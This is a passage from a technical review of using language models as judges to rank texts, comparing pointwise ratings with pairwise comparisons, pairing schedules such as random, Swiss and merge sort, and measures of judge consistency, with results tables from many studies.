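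The effect of ties is clearest for GPT-5. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested it on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and also compared the two answers directly. The ratings tied on 59.8% of pairs and the comparisons on 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, the ratings agreed with the reference on 60.5% of pairs and the comparisons on 80.6%.

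When the ratings tied on a pair and the reference did not, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. If the ratings had broken their ties that accurately, they would have been right on about 77% of pairs, so ties explain most of the 20-point gap. This is weaker evidence about human judgement than the tests on political texts, because 500 of the pairs were easy ones that put a helpful answer beside a deliberately bad one, and because the study took the dataset's reference scores as given.

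The way a study counts ties can hide the problem. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B and rejects C. It gets two pairs right and ties the third, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.67. A common variant that adjusts for ties gives 0.82, although the judge has not ranked A against B. Gondara and colleagues found that yes/no verdicts scored best of five formats for two of their three judges with the adjustment, but last for two judges without it. The unadjusted figure is the better one for a school that has to break ties at random.

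### Experiments that favoured comparison

The main early evidence for pairwise comparison comes from Liusie and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, all now obsolete. One test set had 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each, which people had scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The models either rated each summary from 1 to 10 or compared every pair in both orders. A third method, G-Eval, used longer instructions and probability-weighted ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores, averaged over the four qualities.

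| Judge | Plain rating | Weighted rating, longer instructions | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 3B | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Plain ratings were close to useless, partly because the software sampled each rating from the judge's probabilities, which adds noise that taking the most likely number would avoid. Weighted ratings made up most of the shortfall for the Llama 2 models but not for the FLAN-T5 models. Comparing all pairs beat the weighted ratings in 17 of the 24 combinations of six judges and four qualities.

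Results on other texts were similar. For replies in 60 conversations, FLAN-T5 11B's average correlation rose from 0.13 with plain ratings to 0.51 with comparisons. For podcast summaries, it rose from 0.25 to 0.46 for Llama 2 13B. Liusie and colleagues did not try weighted ratings on either set of texts.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama 3.1 8B graded essays by learners of English. Its agreement with human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.021 with plain ratings and 0.633 with comparisons, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure also penalizes grades that are in the right order but all too high or too low, so some of the gap may come from the level of the grades rather than the ranking.

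*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges on chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. People had graded each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and local accuracy, and agreed closely with one another. The test set had 1,766 pairs of answers to the same question. A judge either graded each answer alone or saw both and graded each. The researchers worked out the judge's preference, or a tie, from the two grades, without asking it which answer was better.

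| Judge | Correct preference, answers graded alone | Correct preference, answers graded together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 58% |
| o3 | 45% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 59% |

Two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, gained 14 and 17 points. The grades were whole numbers on a five-point scale, so ties must account for part of the gap, but the grades also improved. GPT-4.1's score for matching the human grade, which gives rare and common grades equal weight, rose from 32 to 39. Seeing a second answer evidently helps the judge decide what deserves a 3 or a 4. Adding three graded examples to the prompt helped much less. The experiment covers only pairs of answers, so it does not show how well either method would rank 100 answers.

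*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) is the largest recent test of a full ranking. The study had six open models estimate the difficulty of 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) and 528 from the exam for physician assistants (PANCE). The reference difficulties are strong because they come from how real candidates answered.

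Each judge rated every question once from 0 to 100 by estimating its percentile among all the exam's questions. It also compared each question with at least 40 others, in both orders. Software chose the opponents so that every question had about the same number. This took 13,520 pairs for the USMLE and 10,680 for PANCE. A Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty on extreme strengths produced the rankings from these comparisons. The table gives Spearman correlations with actual difficulty on 466 USMLE and 370 PANCE questions.

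| Judge | USMLE, rating | USMLE, pairs | PANCE, rating | PANCE, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Comparison gave a higher correlation than rating in 11 of 12 cases, usually by 0.05 to 0.1. All the correlations are modest, since it is hard to guess from a question's wording how many candidates will get it wrong. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of procedure. Gemma 4's ratings had higher correlations than the comparisons of four of the other five judges on the USMLE, and of all five on PANCE.

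Most of the benefit came from the first few opponents. With ten comparisons per question, Gemma 4 scored 0.41 on the USMLE and 0.43 on PANCE, and 30 more added about 0.01. Each pair takes two prompts but counts toward both questions, so ten opponents require ten prompts per question. Each rating used one prompt, and the software took the number as written. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether averaging ten ratings per question would do as well as ten comparisons.

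### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in three ways that could explain the conflict: how the software reads the rating, how strong the judge is, and whether the quality has a natural scale. The table sorts the results by the first two.

| Experiment | How the software read the ratings | Judges | Better procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licht and colleagues | As written | Open, 7B to 72B | Comparison |
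| Licht and colleagues | Probability-weighted | Open, 7B to 72B | Rating, or level |
| Wang and colleagues | Both ways | GPT-4o | Comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | Both ways | Open, 7B to 8B | Rating in 11 of 12 cases |
| Liusie and colleagues | Probability-weighted | Open, up to 13B, 2023 | Comparison in 17 of 24 cases |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | As written | 4B to GPT-4.1 | Grading two together |
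| Xiong and colleagues | As written | Open, 27B to 120B | Comparison in 11 of 12 cases |

The best-supported explanation for the differing results is how the software reads the rating, because three studies changed this while keeping the judge and the texts the same. In the tests on political texts, the change affected which procedure won. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, weighting the ratings cut pairwise comparison's lead from 5.7 points to 2.5. The 2023 results on summaries are consistent with this, although the longer instructions may have contributed. The two studies from 2025 and 2026 in which comparison won almost everywhere used the ratings as written, so weighting might have narrowed their gaps too.

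Small models do poorly when asked only to choose the better of two texts. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 79.3% of RewardBench pairs with weighted ratings, but on at most 74.2% when it had to name the better answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to make use of a second text. Position bias is another cause. When the same model could also declare a tie, combining its separate verdicts on the two orders of the texts gave 56.7% accuracy, while adding the probabilities from both orders before deciding gave 73.1%.

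Other ways of showing two texts avoid much of this weakness. When Llama 3.1 8B scored both answers in one prompt instead of naming a winner, its accuracy rose to 76.8%. *MENLO* also used this format, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained about as much from seeing two answers as GPT-4.1 did. On the political texts, ratings beat comparisons by the widest margins with Llama 3.1 8B, but they also did better with the 72-billion-parameter model. Comparing therefore does less harm with a stronger judge, but only the results for GPT-4o suggest that it becomes the better choice.

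Ratings plausibly work when a quality has a natural scale, but there is little direct evidence for this. Fear runs from none to extreme, so a judge can rate the fear in one survey answer without seeing the others. An exam question's percentile depends on hundreds of other questions that the judge has not seen, and Xiong and colleagues think this is why ratings did worse on exam questions. Chatbot answers fall somewhere between these two cases.

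A missing scale does not seem to be the main cause of the gap between grading answers alone and grading them together. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave the judge a detailed description of each grade, the accuracy of its preferences rose by 2.5 points on average when it graded answers alone and by about 1 point when it graded them together, which still left a gap of around 15 points. In the political tests, worked examples, which should also teach a scale, raised Qwen2.5 32B's correlation on survey answers from 0.71 to 0.85 when it gave ratings. They raised it at least as much when it made comparisons, from 0.68 to 0.85, so they probably taught the judge what counts as fear rather than how to use the scale.

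Pairwise comparison can still match human rankings poorly when people find the quality hard to define. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare debate arguments for logic, persuasiveness and reasonableness. The best correlations with the human ranking were between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the coefficient. Only one online worker had judged each pair, so that ranking is noisy. The researchers did not test ratings.

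Comparisons can also do worse than ratings if they are done carelessly. Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare all the answers to each question once, always listing the answers in the same order in the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the last of four answers 45% of the time and Nemotron 3 Nano picked the first 68% of the time, when chance would give 25%. The resulting rankings agreed less with the reference than plain ratings from 0 to 100 did. The reference was GPT-4's scores, so this result doesn't show which procedure is closer to human ratings, but the position bias is clear without the reference.

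### The newest models

None of these researchers ran both procedures on a 2026 frontier model. The most recent commercial model tested with both is GPT-5, from August 2025, and that test covered only pairs of answers. Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o only for ratings, and its correlation on the advertisements was 0.92, the same as Qwen2.5 72B's.

Xiong and colleagues also collected one rating per question from Claude Opus 5. On the 201 USMLE and 158 PANCE questions they had held back, its correlations were 0.44 and 0.49. The best single set of comparisons, from Gemma 4, reached 0.43 and 0.45 after the researchers combined it with simple features such as question length. The samples are too small to distinguish scores this close, but Claude Opus 5, the stronger model, did about as well reading each question once as Gemma 4 did making more than 20,000 comparisons per exam.

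Nobody knows whether pairwise comparison would have improved Claude Opus 5's results. Commercial services often withhold probabilities, so a school using such a model would probably have to rely on plain ratings, the method that comparison has beaten by the widest margins. A stronger model might also use more of the scale and tie less often, but GPT-5 still gave both texts the same rating in most pairs.

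## Simulations and experiments with random pairing

In the test on medical exam questions, Gemma 4's ranking barely improved after each question had been compared with ten of the hundreds available. This suggests that most pairs don't need to be compared. Software chose the pairs so that every question had about the same number of comparisons, whereas random pairing leaves the choice to chance.

### Ranking sentences, claims and patients by Elo

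Yoon and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on random pairing. They wanted rankings for classification because a yes/no prompt fixes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, while a ranking lets the user choose the cutoff. They had first tried telling the judge which kind of mistake was worse. Asking for fewer false alarms had no useful effect, and asking for fewer missed cases worked only on the sentences.

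Besides sentences and clinical claims, the researchers ranked hospital patients by their risk of dying within 30 days of discharge. The discharge notes were often longer than 8,000 tokens, so the researchers had to summarize them to fit two in a prompt on ordinary hardware. They measured ranking quality by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item (such as a grammatical sentence) ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect separation.

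They compared random pairing with two other schedules. The *Swiss* schedule, borrowed from chess, pairs items with similar scores. The software sorts the items by Elo rating, cuts the list into groups of eight, and within each group pairs first with eighth, second with seventh, and so on. The *graph-based* schedule uses chains of past comparisons to measure how far apart items are. If A has been compared with B and B with C, then A and C are two steps apart. The software pairs the items that are furthest apart first, which reduces rematches and quickly links the whole list through comparisons.

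Random pairing already did well in the early rounds, and the three schedules ended with similar scores. Scores levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, or 500 to 1,000 calls for a list of 100. They levelled off sooner on the smaller dataset, so the researchers suspected that longer lists need more rounds.

The model reads much more text in a tournament than when it answers one yes/no question per item, so the fairer baseline was to ask the yes/no question many times and rank the items by their share of yes answers. At the same number of passes through the data, the tournaments usually ranked the items better, though repeated questions sometimes did better on the sentences. Yoon and colleagues did not test ratings on a finer scale or ratings weighted by probability, so their results don't show whether random pairing beats the best form of pointwise rating.

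They also turned the rankings back into yes/no decisions and computed F1, which combines the share of accepted items that are truly positive with the share of positive items that the judge accepts.

| Task and judge | F1, one yes/no answer | F1, tournament | AUROC, tournament | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.825 | Random |
| Sentences, GPT-4o-mini | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.928 | Graph-based |
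| Claims, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.502 | 0.651 | 0.828 | Random |
| Claims, GPT-4o-mini | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.883 | Swiss |

These numbers come from the published paper. In an earlier preprint, Yoon and colleagues gave F1 scores in the text that conflicted with those in the table.

The F1 comparison favors the tournament. For each row, the researchers picked the round with the best AUROC and then the best cutoff, using the same labelled data on which they reported the score. The yes/no baseline had no round or cutoff to tune. The largest gain, Llama's on the sentences, is also less impressive than it looks. The precision, recall and accuracy of the yes/no answers imply that about 69% of the sentences were grammatical, so accepting every sentence would give an F1 of about 0.82. Llama's yes/no answers scored 0.671 because they rejected nearly half of the grammatical sentences, and moving the cutoff fixes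 most of that without any better judgement. The accuracy figures are more convincing, since the tournament's best cutoff was right 80% of the time and accepting every sentence would be right 69% of the time.

AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but it measures only how well a ranking separates two classes. With 69% of sentences grammatical, about 43% of random pairs contain one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In the other pairs, both sentences have the same label, so the labels can't be used to check the judge's choice. Ten to 20 rounds were enough to separate the two classes, but a school that wants its 40th and 60th essays in the right order may need more.

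Two of the smaller models in the experiment failed. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answered the yes/no prompt with the start of its reasoning, so the software marked every answer wrong and the baseline was unusable. Phi-tiny-MoE ranked the patients worse than chance. Yoon and colleagues suspect it was picking the patient more likely to survive. Further rounds cannot correct a misread question, because the answers are reversed in every round.

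### Losing four fifths of the comparisons

*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy is lost by ranking from a random subset of comparisons. Five open models, all now obsolete, compared the news summaries from the 2023 experiments, 16 per article, in every possible pair and both orders, for a total of 240 comparisons per article. The researchers then ranked the summaries using 48 of the 240 comparisons, drawn at random, and repeated the draw 100 times. Each summary appeared in six of the 48 on average. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores, averaged over the same four qualities as in 2023.

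| Judge | All 240, win ratio | 48, win ratio | 48, Bradley-Terry on wins | 48, average probability | 48, Bradley-Terry on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.278 | 0.216 | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.268 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.393 | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.377 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.381 | 0.297 | 0.319 | 0.311 | 0.332 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 0.436 | 0.341 | 0.366 | 0.384 | 0.426 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.347 | 0.385 |
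| Average | 0.378 | 0.295 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.358 |

Dropping 80% of the comparisons lowered the win ratio's performance by 0.083 on average, more than a fifth of its value. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent, to the same wins and losses recovered 0.022. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins recovered 0.029. Doing both recovered 0.063, about three quarters of the loss. The exception was Mistral 7B, where doing both recovered less than half.

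The method treats each comparison as a separate "expert" with an opinion about the difference in quality between two texts, and multiplies the opinions together. In one version, the expert is an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the difference in strength and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the chance that the first text wins, the software chooses the strengths that maximize the sum of

p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))

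over all comparisons, where p is the judge's probability for the first text. With p always 1 or 0, this is the ordinary model. A plain win count treats probabilities of 0.55 and 0.9 as the same win. Here a 0.55 suggests a difference of 0.2 and a 0.9 suggests 2.2, so one comparison says how far apart the texts are as well as which is better. In a simpler version, the expected difference is proportional to p − 0.5, and the strengths have an exact formula. The two versions performed almost equally well.

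The losses were smaller on longer lists. Liusie and colleagues also ranked 1,056 stories and 658 reading-comprehension questions. Cutting the comparisons per text from 50 to five lowered the correlation by 0.025 on average when the software averaged probabilities, and by only 0.008 when it fitted the model.

These gains require access to the language model's probabilities. If a service returns only the written answer, the software can still fit a statistical model to the wins. Doing so recovered about a quarter of the loss on the summaries.

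The study also tested whether to ask about each pair in both orders. Llama 2 7B had a strong position bias, giving the first text an average probability of 0.78, while Mistral 7B's average was 0.51. The researchers added a correction for the average bias to the fitted model and compared asking once about many pairs with asking twice about half as many. The two did about equally well, and asking once often did better when there were few comparisons. So asking about each pair only once need not make random pairing worse.

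### Choosing pairs in advance

Liusie and colleagues tested a rule for choosing pairs instead of drawing them at random. It picks each new pair based on how uncertain the difference between the two items' scores is, given the pairs already in the schedule. The rule doesn't use the judge's answers, so the software can list all the pairs beforehand, as it can with random pairing.

With 48 comparisons, the chosen pairs raised the average correlation by 0.017 for the win ratio and by 0.006 for the model fitted to probabilities. The advantage disappeared as the number of comparisons grew. For these summaries, how the software read the answers mattered about ten times as much as the choice of pairs.

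### Swiss rounds

A Swiss schedule uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. In the six-essay example, A, B and C each win in round one. A Swiss draw could then pair A with B, C with D, and E with F, all neighbours in the true order. Only a direct comparison can separate neighbours, so more of the comparisons go where they are needed. However, the software has to wait for each round to finish before it can choose the next pairs. It also needs Elo or a fitted model at the end, because strong essays meet strong opponents and win counts bunch together.

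*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) used this design to grade search results for mathematics problems. For each of 1,000 problems, GPT-OSS-120B compared 150 candidates two at a time and judged which was more relevant. After a random first round, each candidate met the one with the closest number of wins among those it had not yet faced. Twenty rounds took about 1,500 comparisons per problem, compared with 11,175 for all pairs. The resulting order disagreed with the all-pairs order on about 700 pairs, a Kendall coefficient of about 0.87. This coefficient measures how closely the method reproduces the model's own all-pairs ranking, not whether that ranking is correct.

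*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar result for ranking language models by their answers. Its Swiss-style schedule matched people's preferences on the Chatbot Arena website almost exactly as well as a full round-robin did.

Neither experiment included a random schedule with the same number of comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) included one in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, which simulates people choosing between a model's outputs. They gave 100 items true values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with those values.

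Comparing all pairs took 4,950 comparisons and reached about 0.96. With about 550 comparisons, random pairing did worst when items were ranked by win counts or Elo. It did better with a Bradley-Terry fit, and only pure Swiss schedules beat that combination. Schedules with half their rounds random and half Swiss did not beat it. When random pairing used as many comparisons as all pairs, the results were similar.

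The best method was a Swiss variant called Swiss InfoGain, which prioritizes pairs whose outcome is closest to 50/50. It is unclear how many comparisons it saves, because Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that it used around 550 in one experiment (about a ninth of all pairs) but just under 2,500 on average in another (about half). Their pseudocode for the Bradley-Terry fit also stops after 20 small steps, which may leave the fit short of its best value and make random pairing look worse than it is.

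### Merge sort against random pairs

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes PAIRS, a method that replaces random pairing with a merge sort. It sorts small groups of texts, then merges two sorted groups by repeatedly comparing the best remaining text of each. The basic version treats every answer as correct. Another version, PAIRS-beam, keeps several possible merged lists when the judge's probability of preferring one text is near one half, then returns the list whose neighbouring texts are in the most probable order.

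When ranking the same sets of 16 summaries by coherence, the basic version needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo with random pairs to reach a similar correlation with human scores. Sorting 16 summaries takes at most 49 comparisons, so by that ratio Elo needed roughly 160 of the 240.

Much of this gap may come from Elo. Liu and colleagues compared PAIRS only with Elo and plain win rates, but the 2024 study of random subsets found that a model fitted to probabilities recovers most of what random pairs lose. The two studies share the summaries, the four human scores and two of the judges. With 48 random comparisons and the fitted model, Mistral 7B averaged 0.33 and Llama 2 7B averaged 0.27. With models of the same names, the basic PAIRS averaged 0.23 and 0.20, and PAIRS-beam averaged 0.27 and 0.23. These numbers don't settle which method is better, because the prompts differed and the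 random draws came from answers in both orders. They do make it doubtful that sorting needs only a third as many comparisons as random pairing with the best available fit.

For long lists, Liu and colleagues first rank a sample, 100 stories in their test, and then place each remaining story by binary search, which takes about seven comparisons. Each placement depends on a short chain of answers, so an early mistake can put a story in the wrong half of the list.

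### Finding only the best items

Methods that choose pairs adaptively save the most comparisons when the user wants only the top of the list. In the simulations of *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026), an adaptive method using 45 comparisons found the best of 15 alternatives in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs at three rising levels of noise. Comparing all 105 pairs found it in 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5% of runs.

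Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, tested this idea on search results with real judges. Their best method, from a 2017 paper by Mohajer, Suh and Elmahdy, splits 100 passages into groups and runs a knockout tournament in each. It then puts the group winners in a heap and repeatedly takes the best remaining passage until it has ten. The table shows average NDCG@10 on the two TREC sets for FLAN-T5-XL, with each method limited to a fixed number of calls.

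| Method | 100 calls | 250 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group knockouts | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Heapsort | 6.6 | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| Bubble sort | 55.9 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| Quicksort | 54.5 | 56.2 | 63.8 |

If heapsort is stopped early, it returns an unfinished heap, which is useless as a ranking. The knockouts had peaked by 250 calls, and heapsort passed them at 300 calls.

Averaged over seven test sets with no limit on calls, the knockouts and quicksort both scored 56.8, but the knockouts used 232 calls and quicksort used 1,669, about seven times as many. The other two sorts scored higher, with heapsort at 59.0 using 1,409 calls and bubble sort at 60.4 using 941. Part of bubble sort's lead comes from Touché, where keeping close to the keyword order helps.

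Part of the saving came from making only one call per pair, with the order of the two passages chosen at random. Position bias then favours each passage about equally often, and over many comparisons it acts like random noise. The knockouts peaked at 68.0 after 250 calls with this method, compared with 67.0 after 450 calls when each pair was judged in both orders. Position bias was common in this judge, which changed its answer on 20.6% of 1.2 million pairs when the passages were swapped. Random pairing can do the same without extra calls by shuffling the two items in each prompt.

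The knockouts' advantage over bubble sort shrinks as the measure covers more of the ranking. With 300 calls, the knockouts led by 6.5 points on the top ten and by 0.3 on the top 50. With 350 calls, bubble sort led on the top 50. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues did not test random pairing, and their results give little reason to prefer knockouts for a complete ranking.

### Single elimination

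In *Arena-Lite* (2025), Son, Oh and colleagues rank language models with knockout tournaments. For each test prompt they draw a new random bracket, the judge compares the models' answers, and winners advance until one is left. A bracket of n models takes n − 1 comparisons. One bracket identifies only a champion, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results from hundreds of prompts gives a full ranking.

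They compared the brackets with the common practice of setting every model against one fixed baseline model. The test ranked 19 models and measured the Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. With GPT-4o as the judge and 500 prompts, the correlation was 0.970 for the brackets and 0.964 for the baseline. With 50 prompts it was 0.905 and 0.895. The gap was wider with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, at 0.933 against 0.912. The baseline method did better with the two weakest judges, which had 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. The test did not include random pairing, so it supports direct comparison over a fixed baseline but does not show whether elimination is better than random rounds.

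Elimination also spreads the comparisons unevenly. In a bracket of 64 essays, 32 are compared only once and the winner is compared six times. This suits someone choosing a language model, who cares most about the leaders. But a school would use most of its comparisons on the top essays, and the weakest pupils' places would rest on the fewest comparisons.

### What the simulations assume about mistakes

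Simulated judges make mistakes that are easier to correct than those of real judges. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's judge returns a tie with probability ⅓ · e^(−|difference|/σ), so a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely when two items are equal. An Elo-type curve splits the remaining probability between a win and a loss. The judge therefore rarely makes mistakes on items that are far apart, its answers are independent of each other, and neither position nor length affects its choice.

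The error rate is also uncertain. For a gap of 200 points, their text gives the better item a 72% chance of winning, but their printed formula gives 62%. The pseudocode refers to another formula, under which the better item would almost always win at that gap unless the software rescales the values first. The advantage they report for Swiss pairing therefore applies to an unknown error rate.

Son and colleagues also simulated their method, with a judge whose accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. They multiplied this accuracy by the chance that the better model would win under Bradley-Terry. As the formula is written, the two models' chances of winning add up to the judge's accuracy instead of 1, so it doesn't define what happens in the remaining cases. The gaps between the methods were smaller in the experiment with real judges than in the simulation.

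A real judge that prefers longer essays will favour the same long essay against every opponent, so adding opponents won't correct the error. FLAN-T5-XL's answers also contradict, at least weakly, the assumption that mistakes become less common as items get further apart in the ranking. The model reversed itself on 22.6% of pairs within five places of each other in the keyword ranking and on 20.4% of pairs more than 20 places apart. Keyword rank is only a rough guide to relevance, so the true decline may be steeper.

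The 2024 experiments on summaries avoid this problem because they drew subsets from a real judge's answers, keeping its actual errors. This makes their results more trustworthy, though they come from weak models and lists of 16 items.

### How many random rounds are enough

A short calculation gives the best case for random pairing. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share e of pairs, whatever the distance between the essays, and its mistakes are independent. The worst essay then wins a share e of its comparisons in the long run, the best wins 1 − e, and the others are spread evenly between. After R random rounds, luck in the draw and the judge's mistakes blur these shares. On a long list, the correlation between win counts and the true order is about

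1 / √(1 + (3/(1 − 2e)² − 1) / R)

| Judge's error rate | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The formula does not depend on the number of essays, so the total number of comparisons needed to reach a given correlation grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Yoon and colleagues suspect that larger datasets need more rounds, and they may still be right about Elo, which changes ratings in small steps.

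In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, Llama's scores levelled off, with a best AUROC of about 0.83 on both sentences and claims. If its mistakes were independent, the scores would have kept rising as rounds were added. They most likely stopped because the judge repeats some mistakes and some labels are wrong. Once a ranking has reached that ceiling, only a better judge or prompt will improve it, however many comparisons of any kind are added.

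Swiss pairing needs moderately fewer comparisons than random pairing. By a similar calculation, if GPT-OSS-120B had a perfectly consistent order of its 150 candidates, a ranking by win counts would agree with that order at a Kendall coefficient of about 0.82 after 20 random rounds and 0.87 after 40. The 20 Swiss rounds in *SABER-MATH* reached 0.87 with a judge that was probably less consistent. Swiss pairing therefore needed about half as many comparisons, though fitting a model to the random comparisons instead of counting wins would narrow the gap. But a school can send all its random comparisons at once, while with Swiss pairing it has to wait for the results of each round before sending the next.

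Whether random pairing is good enough depends mainly on how precise the ranking must be. If the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, 20 random rounds on 100 essays take 1,000 calls and leave a typical essay about 12 places from its correct rank. That is accurate enough to tell strong work from weak, or to choose which essays a teacher should reread. Comparing every pair once takes 4,950 calls and reduces the typical error to about four places, which matters if a pupil's exact rank decides a prize or a grade.

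## Audits of pairwise consistency

A school without a reference ranking can still look for contradictions in the judge's answers. It can count the cycles in one set of answers, or collect a second set and see how much the ranking changes.

### The coefficient of consistency

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned the number of cycles into a score in 1940. Suppose the judge has compared every pair of n items once, without ties, and item i has won s_i times. The number of cycles is

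T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of possible groups of three items. In a group without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 groups, so the sum counts all the groups without a cycle.

The largest possible number of cycles, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The *coefficient of consistency* is

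ζ = 1 − T/T_max

The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. In the six-essay example, where the judge's only mistake is preferring C to A, the win counts are 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0. One essay beats both others in 6 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 19 of the 20 groups of three, which leaves one cycle. The maximum for six essays is 8 cycles, so ζ is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

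A single wrong judgment between two essays d places apart in the true order creates d − 1 cycles. Preferring F to A would create four cycles and lower ζ to 0.5. Preferring B to A would create none, so ζ would stay at 1 even though the two best essays were in the wrong order.

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three on average, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. On long lists, the consistency coefficient ζ is therefore close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups of three that form a cycle. If the judge gets each pair wrong at random with probability e, however far apart the two essays are, r is about e(1 − e) and ζ is about (1 − 2e)².

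A judge with a low ζ can still rank accurately if its mistakes are independent. An error rate of 10% gives a ζ of only about 0.64, but if that judge compared every pair of 100 essays, the win counts would correlate with the true order at about 0.99, because each essay's score averages over 99 opponents.

The formula doesn't allow ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a measure that does, which counts the fewest answers one would have to change to reach a valid order. In the six-essay example that number is one. But reversing any of the three answers in the cycle would work, and each choice puts a different essay first, so the repair doesn't show which answer was wrong.

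### Two kinds of consistency

Pokharel and colleagues compared ζ with a second check, Kendall's coefficient between the rankings from two runs of the whole procedure. In principle, a judge can pass either check and fail the other. A judge that picked a random order at the start of each run and answered accordingly would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated. A judge that always gave the same cyclic answers would produce the same ranking every time.

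They first simulated judges that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with equally spaced item strengths θ. They adjusted the spacing to produce chosen values of ζ and generated 100 full sets of answers for each value. Rankings with a higher ζ were closer to the true order. Agreement between two independent runs also depended on the length of the list. At a ζ of 0.5, it was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, because each item on the longer list has 99 opponents instead of 19.

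In a second simulation, with 30 items and a ζ of about 0.86, the average estimate of ζ was the same whether the software kept 20% of the pairs or all of them, while agreement between runs rose from 0.55 to 1.0. The perfect agreement doesn't show that the judge is consistent, because both runs drew their pairs from the same set of answers and so were identical when every pair was included. A real judge might answer some pairs differently if asked again.

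The real data came from two settings where rankings decide who gets help first. Three datasets contain questionnaires from people seeking homeless services in St. Louis: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The judge had to pick the household more likely to need help again within two years. The fourth dataset contains 500 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department, and the judge had to choose which patient to see first.

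The judges were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each judge compared a random 40% of the pairs in one order, then did the same with a fresh 40%. Each run took between 21,000 and 97,000 comparisons. The table leaves out the single adults.

| Judge | Young people, ζ | Young people, agreement | Families, ζ | Families, agreement | Patients, ζ | Patients, agreement |
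|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
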